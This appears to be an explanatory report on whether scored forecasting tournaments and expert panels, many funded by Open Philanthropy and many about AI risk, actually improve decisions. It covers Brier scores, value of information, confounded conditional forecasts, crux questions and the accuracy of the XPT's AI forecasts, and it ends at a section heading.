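# Do forecasting tournaments and expert panels change philanthropic and policy decisions?

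## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and what funders wanted from them

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of asking people for numerical probabilities of future events and checking them against what happens. Experts have long told governments and charities what they expect, but scoring their forecasts is newer. Since 2015 Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropic funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for contests, websites and expert surveys that produce scored forecasts, many of them about artificial intelligence (AI). It hoped the forecasts would help people in governments, in companies and in its own offices make important decisions better. The accuracy of the forecasts does not show whether decisions improved, because an accurate forecast may go unread or may reach a minister who has already decided.

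### Probabilities and how to score them

A probabilistic forecast gives a number for the chance that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as a 30% chance that a certain government falls before 1 January. Verbal forecasts are much less precise. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on the context. Forecasters who use such words can also claim afterwards that the event almost happened or is merely late, which is harder to do when they have given a number and a date.

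The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that does not, and 90% to another that does not, the squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and their average is 0.94 ÷ 3, or about 0.31. Answering 50% to all three would have given a better score of 0.25, because the one confident miss raised the forecaster's average more than the two good answers lowered it.

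Forecasters also get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if she says 90%. But anyone who picks easy questions will look skilled, so a fair comparison needs forecasters who answered the same questions at about the same time.

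In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast the same questions, and the organisers score them on accuracy. An expert panel is a selected group of specialists whom organisers ask for forecasts, often repeatedly, with or without a contest. The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed, is an older, related approach. Its organisers survey chosen experts in rounds for their estimates and reasons, and, as *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* notes, they put less weight on scoring each person. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability, so a one-dollar contract selling for 30 cents implies about a 30% chance.

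### What the IARPA tournament found

Much of the confidence in these methods comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2005 he reported on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. The study had no contest and promised them anonymity, so it measured how experts usually perform rather than how well anyone could.

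The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the contest. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* describes the programme's aim as improving the "accuracy, precision, and timeliness" of intelligence forecasts. From 2011 five research teams competed on questions that the intelligence community chose, ranging from the price of Brent crude oil to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method of pooling forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and that it beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

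The project also ran experiments inside the contest. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive about 45 minutes of probability training or none, and to work alone or in teams. In the second year, they put the first year's 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five teams of twelve. These generalists, chosen for their record of high accuracy, were the first superforecasters. The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. The original scores were on a scale from 0 to 2, so they are halved here to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

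| Second-year forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone began only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25 on a yes-or-no question (the comparison is rough because a few questions had more than two answers). The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as the untrained people working alone were in its last. That early accuracy may matter more to a decision-maker than the final score. The superforecasters also did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if their top ranking had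 been due to luck.

Tetlock and colleagues credited recruitment, training, and teams or markets with gains of about 10% each, and better statistical averaging of the forecasts with a further 35%. Their method moved the average probability away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. The usual reason for doing this is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so a plain average is too close to 50%.

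Psychologists still dispute the gains from training and teamwork. Volunteers in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data with a model that separates underlying ability from those choices, and the effects of training and teams shrank, disappeared and in some cases reversed. Mellers replied in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that knowing which questions to take, and when, is part of what a good forecaster does. She proposed a joint experiment in which everyone would answer every question within the same period. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports a later trial in which people randomly assigned to about 30 minutes of training became more accurate than a control group by about half a standard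 deviation. But they too could decide how many questions to attempt, so the trial does not resolve the objection. The evidence is stronger that the project beat the rival teams, because IARPA scored every team's pooled forecasts by one measure on one set of questions.

All of this evidence is about accuracy. IARPA did not test whether analysts or officials who saw the better probabilities acted differently as a result. Tetlock and colleagues also hoped that public scoring would make the parties to a polarised debate more careful and quicker to change their minds, but they only suspected that it would. In 2022 Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that US intelligence analysis for policymakers still looked as it had for decades. It added that a forecasting platform "is not enough" without care over the questions and how the results reach leaders.

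Tetlock's circle took a similar view. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he co-founded, announced itself in December 2022, it called the early research "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap" and said that forecasting had yet to realise its potential as a tool for decisions. It also argued that because all decisions rest on some prediction, more accurate predictions should lead to better decisions. That is plausible and may well hold on average, but it assumes that the prediction concerns something the decision depends on and that the decision-maker will listen. The tournament's questions did not need to meet either condition. For example, "Will Silvio Berlusconi leave office before 1 January 2012?" was an excellent question for scoring forecasters, whether or not any official's decision depended on the answer.

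### What Open Philanthropy said it wanted

Open Philanthropy funded forecasting with the explicit aim of improving decisions. It has made forecasting grants since 2015, and its AI governance team handled them for years. In February 2024 it announced forecasting as a separate grantmaking area, with two full-time staff since January. Earlier text on the programme's web page, *Forecasting*, dates the launch to 2023, perhaps because Benjamin Tereick joined that August to lead the work.

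Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, gave the main goal as realising "the promise of forecasting as a way to improve high-stakes decisions". He was keen on projects that would get relevant decision-makers to adopt forecasting as a tool, and on projects that would supply accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence their decisions. He wrote that the team did not yet know which type was most promising and would keep exploring how forecasting might have an effect. It would also keep funding research and the forecasting community, as preconditions for useful forecasts.

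The word "plausibly" sets a low bar, since a forecast on a question that could influence a minister meets it even if the minister never sees the number. On its later web page, also called *Forecasting*, the programme went further and said it wanted the relevant decision-makers to actually take the forecasts into account. It put particular weight on catastrophic risks, including those from AI and biotechnology. After Coefficient Giving closed the separate fund in March 2026, it still described the purpose in much the same way and went on making some forecasting grants from other budgets.

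The organisations that took part do quite different work. FRI runs research tournaments and expert panels and, according to its *About FRI*, also estimates the likely effects of particular government policies. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022 to forecast long-term dangers and argue about them, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* recounts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began publishing in November 2025, surveys AI experts repeatedly. Metaculus collects and combines probabilities from users of its public website, and also runs tournaments for paying organisations. *Metaculus* (2024), a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, explains the support by the need for more accurate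 forecasts in fields such as AI and pandemic preparedness.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells forecasts by superforecasters to clients. It reserves the term "superforecaster" for its own forecasters, and its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that the professional forecasters at Metaculus are good but do not qualify. Most other writers use the term more loosely. The Swift Centre, a British organisation, employs small groups of experienced forecasters to give probabilities, with written reasons, on questions that matter to policy or to a client. The RAND Forecasting Initiative pooled the forecasts of several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public on geopolitics, technology and policy. It replaced INFER, a University of Maryland programme that RAND says began in 2022 with seed money from Open Philanthropy. RAND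 has since ended the initiative and kept the site up as an archive.

### From a grant to a better outcome

Several things have to happen before a grant to one of these organisations leads to a better outcome. The grant has to produce a forecast on a question that bears on a choice somebody faces. Someone with a say in that choice has to see the forecast in time, trust it, and decide differently than they would have without it. That decision then has to lead to a better outcome. If any of these steps fails, the grant doesn't improve the outcome, however accurate the forecast.

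When people say a forecast "had influence", they may mean anything from a mention in a footnote to a life saved. These claims fall into five levels, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. A health ministry must decide whether to order vaccine against a new strain of bird flu, and a forecasting platform puts the chance of sustained human spread by June at 12%.

1. Cited. The ministry's annual report on preparedness mentions the 12% in a footnote. The author may have added it after finishing the argument.
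2. Consulted. The official in charge reads the forecast before the meeting and rings the platform to ask how the forecasters reached their figure. Nobody can tell from this whether the call made a difference.
3. Named as a reason. The minutes list the forecast among the grounds for ordering the vaccine. This is stronger, but officials also collect reasons for what they already meant to do.
4. Changed the decision. The ministry had drafted a refusal, on the assumption that the risk was about 2%, and reversed it after the 12% figure arrived. The draft is evidence of the counterfactual.
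5. Improved the outcome. The flu spreads, and the vaccine saves people who would have died had the refusal stood.

Level five is hard to establish from one case, partly because records are poor and partly because a wise decision can turn out badly. If the 12% forecast is right, there is about a seven in eight chance that the flu will not spread and the ministry will be left with vaccine it did not need, but ordering may still have been the wise choice. To show that forecasts improve outcomes, a researcher needs to study many decisions or carefully estimate what each option was worth at the time.

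The levels also don't always come in order. A forecast in a confidential memo can change a decision without ever being cited, so a thin public record is only weak evidence that a forecast had no effect, and no evidence that it had one. The remedy is to record how forecasts are used while the decision is being made. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for a new forecasting programme in US intelligence, includes a standing review of how forecasts influenced decisions and what resulted. Without such records, an outsider can usually verify influence only up to level three and must rely on the official's account for anything beyond that.

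## When a forecast can change a decision

A decision-maker may read a forecast in time, trust it, and still have no reason to act on it. Whether she has a reason depends on her options, what she expects from each, and how much the forecast could change those expectations. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer explained how to calculate this in a 1961 book on statistical decisions.

### The decision threshold and the value of information

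A manager has two options. Option A yields 100 units of benefit if a certain event happens and 20 if it does not. Option B yields 60 either way. If the event has probability p, option A's expected yield is 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p. The options are equally good when 20 + 80p = 60, so p = 0.5. This is her decision threshold, the probability at which she would switch options. More generally, if A yields h when the event happens and l when it does not, and B always yields b, the threshold is (b − l) ÷ (h − l).

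She starts out believing that the event has a 65% chance, so she prefers A and expects 72 units. A panel of forecasters then puts the chance at 63%. This lowers A's expected value to 70.4 units, which is still more than the 60 she expects from the alternative. Even if 63% is exactly right, the revision has no value to her because she still chooses A.

Now suppose that the panel can look into the matter more deeply before she chooses. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it will come back with 80% and a 0.3 chance that it will come back with 30%. (These average to 65%, as they should. If she expected the panel to raise her estimate on average, she ought to have raised it already.) If the panel reports 80%, she chooses A and expects 84. If it reports 30%, A is worth only 44, so she switches to B and gets 60. Before the panel reports, she can therefore expect 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 60 = 76.8 units.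 That is 4.8 more than the 72 she would get without the panel, and the 4.8 is the value of information. In symbols, with a for the option and s for the forecast she receives:

VOI = E_s[ max_a E(result | a, s) ] − max_a E(result | a)

The first term is the best result she can expect after hearing a forecast, averaged over all the forecasts she might receive. The second is the best she can expect if she chooses now. In the example, only the 30% report changes her choice, so the whole gain is 0.3 × (60 − 44) = 4.8 units. She should pay at most that much for the panel's work. If waiting for it would lose her 5 units, she does better to choose A today. Even a perfect forecast would raise her expected result by only 14 units, to 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 60 = 86.

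The gain also depends on the panel's accuracy. Suppose the panel is badly overconfident, and the event happens 67% of the time when it reports 80% and 60% of the time when it reports 30%. A manager who follows the panel will choose B when it reports 30%, even though A would have given her an average of 68 in those cases. Her expected result falls to 69.6, below the 72 she would have had by ignoring the panel.

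### Accurate forecasts that guide few people

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited bids in 2025 and early 2026 for AI tools that support forecasting and reasoning. It asked for forecasts that were both more accurate and more relevant, and said relevant forecasts should guide action. Its example of a forecast that doesn't was a candidate's chance of winning an election moving from 45% to 60%. The election may matter a great deal, but the shift has no clear policy implications for most individual actors.

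Most people have no option that they would take at 60% and refuse at 45%. But a manufacturer that must decide by the summer whether to build a plant, and whose profits depend on which party sets the tariffs, might have a threshold of 50%, so a change from 60% to 45% would change its decision. The usefulness of a forecast therefore depends on who will use it and what their alternatives are, as well as on the question.

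A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, a charity that has made many forecasting grants, thinks that more spending on precise calibration is probably not worthwhile, because no important institution seems able to make use of the difference between a 63% forecast and a 65% one. The grantmaker, who is also a superforecaster, was giving a personal view.

The arithmetic largely supports this. A two-point revision changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the old and new forecasts. The two options are then almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one loses little. If option B yielded 71.2 units, the manager's threshold would be 64%. A revision from 65% to 63% would switch her from A to B, and she would gain 0.8 units.

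The grantmaker makes an exception for finance, where a trader can profit from a small edge many times over. Small gains may also count when the stakes are very large. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper that members of Founders Pledge paid for, argues that even modest gains in information over a planning horizon of one to five years would save a massive number of lives in expectation. But the gains still have to push some decision across a threshold. The argument about 63% and 65% also does not apply to a forecast that moves someone from 65% to 30%, the kind that helped the manager.

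### Why "if policy X, then Y" may not show what the policy does

Coefficient Giving suggested conditional forecasts as one way to make forecasts more relevant, for example an estimate of emissions if a government introduces a carbon tax at a certain rate. These suit policy choices because the policy usually changes the probability of the outcome. The manager needed only one probability because her choice had no effect on whether the event happened. A health ministry deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic needs two, one for if it closes them and one for if it keeps them open.

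1. The organisers name the options (close schools, keep them open) and an outcome that someone can check, such as more than 10,000 deaths by June.
2. Forecasters give the probability of that outcome if the ministry closes schools, and separately if it keeps them open.
3. The ministry weighs each probability against the costs of that option and chooses.
4. In June the organisers score the forecast for the option that the ministry took. They discard the other one, because nobody will ever learn what would have happened. In a conditional prediction market, the traders who bet on the other option get their money back.

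Conditional forecasts can stay correct even when they change a decision. A warning of many Covid cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases and makes the warning wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single probability can be correct, since a high forecast leads to few cases and a low one to many. But the conditional forecast "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is correct, and it remains correct after the government reads it.

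Boeken and colleagues show that this holds in general only under two conditions. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and nothing else may influence both the action and the outcome. Governments often break the second condition because they act on what they know about the danger. In the table's invented example, an outbreak has a 20% chance of being severe, and closing schools halves the risk of mass deaths in both severe and mild outbreaks. The ministry can see hospital data that the forecasters cannot, and it closes schools in 80% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones.

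| Chance of more than 10,000 deaths | Schools close | Schools stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 30% | 60% |
| Mild outbreak | 2% | 4% |
| Accurate conditional forecast | 21% | 7% |
| Result if the ministry ignored severity | 7.6% | 15.2% |

The ministry closes schools in 24% of outbreaks (16% severe and 8% mild), so two-thirds of closures happen in severe outbreaks. An accurate forecaster must say that mass deaths are three times as likely if schools close than if they stay open. A minister who took this as the effect of closing schools would keep them open and double the risk of mass deaths. The forecast would still be correct and earn an excellent Brier score.

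*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to conditional markets in 2015, using an election in which a third factor drove both the winner and the risk of nuclear attack. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a more familiar example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay criticising futarchy, the proposal that governments should choose policies by comparing conditional markets. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk a little at most. Dynomight concludes that conditional markets should be weighed as sceptically as observational studies, as one piece of information.

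The essay argues that the problem remains even when the market price alone determines the decision, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% likely) or always lands tails. The organisers will toss whichever coin's contract trades higher and refund everyone who bought the other. A trader should pay more for B, even though it is slightly less likely to land heads. If other traders discover that it always lands tails, they will drive its price down and he will get his money back, and if it always lands heads he wins. Critics replied in the essay's comments that this logic weakens once a contract is likely to trade highest, because the trader can no longer count on a refund. They think the best option might still trade highest even if the other prices are wrong, but the dispute remains unsettled.

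One fix is for the organisers to ask about severe and mild outbreaks separately, which recovers the first two rows of the table if they know the ministry will act on severity. Another is for the ministry to choose partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the ministry always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule always rewards forecasters for honest answers, but a lottery weighted towards the better options can reward honesty. A lottery also breaks the link between the choice and the ministry's private knowledge, as it does in a medical trial. But few ministers would close schools by lottery, so most conditional forecasts about policy remain weak evidence of what the policy would do.

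### Crux questions and conditional trees

Whoever chooses the forecasting questions can look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would noticeably move a disputed belief or decision. A factor can be important without being a crux. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper about the large language models behind chatbots, describes running a forecasting program several times on questions such as whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. If every run reaches the same conclusion about the airline's cash position, cash is not a crux of the forecast, even if the airline's survival depends heavily on it.

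FRI has tried to find cruxes systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier research had focused on finding accurate forecasters and paid very little attention to choosing what to forecast. Their test case was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's estimate of that risk. Most interviewees gave a chain of such events at successive dates, which the paper calls a conditional tree. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not happen.

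The score measures how much uncertainty the answer would remove. For a probability x, the uncertainty is the entropy H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is 1 at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. If U is the ultimate outcome and c the crux event, the score is

H(P(U)) − [ P(c) × H(P(U | c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U | not c)) ]

and McCaslin and colleagues divide this by H(P(U)) to get the share of the uncertainty that the answer would resolve on average. Imagine a forecaster who puts a catastrophe at 5%. She thinks a certain warning sign is 20% likely and would raise her estimate to 15%, while its absence would lower it to 2.5%. The warning sign scores about 10%. Another event would raise her estimate all the way to 50%, but she gives it one chance in a thousand, and it scores about 0.4%.

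The researchers used this measure to compare 13 questions from their interviews with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the problem of keeping superintelligent AI under control, scored 0.28%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because popular platform questions are often interesting in themselves and nobody had picked these as indicators of extinction.

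The result rests on eight people, all fairly sceptical of the danger, who made difficult judgments very quickly. They also predicted how they would change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong. The first questions do not resolve until 2030. Even the best question would remove only about a sixteenth of the average forecaster's uncertainty.

A deeper limit is that the score measures how much a belief moves, while the manager cared about the result of a choice. Suppose she can hire a second panel, which will report either 100% (chance 0.3) or 50% (chance 0.7). Its report would remove more of her uncertainty than the first panel's (0.23 bits against 0.16), so it would score higher, but it would be worth nothing to her. At 100% she chooses A, and at 50% the options are equal, so she cannot do better than the 72 she already had. McCaslin and colleagues assume that if the ultimate question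 bears strongly on present policy, its best indicators will too. That is often a reasonable guess, but one still has to ask which option the answer would favour.

They also did not require the links in their trees to be causal. One of their higher-scoring questions is about revenue from deep learning, the technology behind current AI. Rising revenue may be a good indicator that dangerous systems are coming sooner, but a government that held revenue down would not necessarily reduce the danger. The school closures went wrong in the same way.

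The work was also slow and expensive, so researchers are now trying to automate it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to write a crux for each of 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, and measured how far the market price moved when each crux resolved. The best model's cruxes averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the largest move, identified in hindsight. The study left out the newest models because they might have learned the outcomes in training.

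Small differences in wording greatly affected how much information a question captured. After thieves took jewels from the Louvre, one model generated a question about whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests on 25 October moved the market by 0.135 bits. By the time the police brought charges four days later, traders had already adjusted, and the second question captured 0.002 bits.

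### Why useful forecasts are hard to get

Eli Lifland, a forecaster active on Metaculus and other platforms since 2020, described much the same steps from a question to an important decision and asked where they fail. He doubted that unwillingness to use forecasts was the main obstacle, at least in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and provides much of the funding. He had seen organisations there that wanted forecasts but did not get usable ones. He named three bottlenecks: writing the important questions, getting forecasters to spend time on them, and getting forecasters to work together.

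Writing the question is hard because officials start with a vague concern, while forecasters need a question whose answer nobody can dispute afterwards. James Newport, a former UK Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, says that senior officials often do not know which risks to look at. People who had built AI forecasting tools for such users told him that the users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted a probability. One of FRI's 75 questions seems to be about whether research on AI safety is making progress. It resolves "yes" only if the leaders of six named organisations tell a survey that their field's work reduced the chance of an unsafe system by 10% or less, and none of the six has won a top paper prize at three conferences. Anyone could check this, but a minister worried about AI safety would struggle to say what a 40% chance of it meant for her.

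Coefficient Giving wanted tools that would break a vague question such as "What will be the overall effect of X?" into measurable parts. This helps, but somebody must still combine the parts to answer the original question. Lifland suggested starting with people who disagree. If one expects transformative AI by 2030 and another not before 2100, the organisers would look for the soonest event about which their forecasts differ.

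Timing is another difficulty, because an answer that arrives in 2030 helps only with decisions that can wait until then or be reversed. FRI began its work on conditional trees in May 2022 and published it in August 2024. Lifland preferred near-term questions because their answers can arrive in time to inform decisions and because forecasters learn from quick results. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes a partial remedy for distant questions, called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's judgments. Organisers can then score forecasters without waiting decades, although the scores measure agreement with other good forecasters.

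Many forecasts also come without reasons. Coefficient Giving observed that a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers. Written reasons also let them combine the forecast with what they already know, without counting the same evidence twice. But contests give forecasters a motive to keep their reasons to themselves. Lifland noticed that when he explained a forecast on Metaculus, other users moved towards it and he lost his advantage. When a tournament on AI progress funded by Open Philanthropy began to require three comments from each forecaster, most wrote very brief and uninformative ones.

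That tournament drew about 25 to 35 forecasters per question, which is not a small number in itself, since the superforecasters in IARPA's contest worked in teams of twelve. The problem was that each forecaster had little reason to make much effort. Lifland spent several months updating forecasts on every Metaculus question due to resolve within a year and a half, because the leaderboard rewarded breadth, and later thought he should have studied a few important questions in depth. He suggested that platforms could give more weight to important questions or pay for comments that change other people's forecasts. He admitted that these ideas were undeveloped, and he was describing platforms as they worked in the early 2020s.

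### Is the process worth more than the number?

Newport and the Founders Pledge grantmaker go further and think these difficulties show that most of the benefit comes from the work that leads to the forecast. In Newport's experience, officials do not care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, but it helps them to discover that two people in the same room who both said "likely" had probabilities 40 points apart in mind. He would count a better-reasoned policy memo as a success even if its advice stayed the same.

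The grantmaker had recently investigated a grant to set up a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Nearly everyone consulted described good forecasts as something like a side effect. They thought the benefit came from having to write useful questions, bring out disagreements, break an argument into parts and record estimates that people could update later. On this view, a funder should pay for institutions that reason this way, and accurate forecasts will follow.

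Exposing a disagreement between advisers helps when their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold and discussion can bring out who is right. Suppose the manager's 65% is the average of one adviser's 85% and another's 45%, and each is equally likely to be right. If they compare notes and discover which of them is right, she will choose A and expect 88 if it is the first, or choose B and get 60 if it is the second. Her expected result rises from 72 to 74. If the advisers were instead at 95% and 55%, they would still be 40 points apart, but both would favour A, so settling the argument would not help her choose.

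The second condition is hard to meet. In FRI's XPT, specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). FRI then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI and used crux questions to look for the source of the disagreement (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that a shared list of such questions may not fully reveal the source, because people often disagree because they see the world differently. Arguments about human extinction are a poor guide to a meeting about next year's gas supply, where the advisers may simply have read different reports. A minister may also learn from a disagreement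 that her advisers cannot resolve, for instance that she should keep her options open.

The best argument for the process is that people who break a problem into parts may think of a new option, C. The formula leaves this benefit out because it takes the options as given. If C yielded 78 units either way, finding it would be worth 6 units to the manager, more than the 4.8 she could gain from the panel. Forecasting exercises may well lead to such discoveries, but the evidence from Newport and the grantmaker is their own experience and that of people they have spoken to, and both have worked to bring forecasting into institutions. Neither compares teams that made numerical forecasts with teams that spent the same hours on an ordinary structured discussion. An organisation could start to test the effect by recording its options and preferred choice before the exercise and reviewing them afterwards.

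The process also can't work for long without accurate forecasts. Two advisers whose estimates are 40 percentage points apart can find out who tends to be right only if someone scores their forecasts, and even a team that reasons carefully may reach a probability on the wrong side of the threshold.

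## How accurate the panels have been on AI

An official who trusts a bad forecast may make a worse decision than she would have made alone, as the manager did when she followed an overconfident panel. FRI has collected two large sets of forecasts about AI, from the XPT in 2022 and from LEAP since 2025. On the AI questions with known answers, specialists and superforecasters mostly expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

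### The XPT's long-range forecasts

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with two groups, superforecasters and specialists in the risks concerned. One group had 80 members and the other 89. FRI has given conflicting accounts of which was larger, but it was probably the superforecasters, since 88 of them answered the questions on AI risk. The recruitment notice from Tetlock's team, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, over periods from under three years to more than thirty. Over four stages, participants refined their own forecasts and worked in teams on written arguments meant to persuade others. FRI gave prizes for good arguments and used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030.

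Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI's staff, reports the median forecasts below. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
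| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 is more than five times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The two groups differed more on AI than on any other risk and agreed most about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

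Karger and colleagues suggest that neither group persuaded the other because people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants also gave more ordinary explanations. One recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, who wrote hasty notes and often waited more than a week for feedback. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and achieved little after the first couple of weeks. Specialists also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%).

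Poor discussion probably explains only part of the failure. The 22 participants in a later FRI project spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, thought they understood one another's arguments by the end, yet they hardly converged.

### The near-term forecasts, scored

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI systems' results on tests. Three covered MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The fourth was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research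 Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One such miss would show little, since an event with a 9% chance should happen 9% of the time. It is fairer to count the four results as one large surprise about the speed of AI progress, because faster progress generally made all of them more likely. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500.

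The errors could have changed a decision. Suppose a ministry in 2022 would have begun preparing for AI with strong mathematical ability if it thought AI had at least a 5% chance of winning Olympiad gold by mid-2025. It would have prepared if it had relied on the specialists' forecast of 8.6%, but not if it had relied on the superforecasters' 2.3%.

The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not overall. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both groups underestimated progress on AI but overestimated it on green technology, where the specialists' errors were larger. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in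 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the specialists had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also did well, and individual forecasters beat neither. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, but none that it beat the trend method. On questions like these, a decision-maker could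 have done about as well by extending the current trend.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

### Should the low extinction estimates guide anyone?

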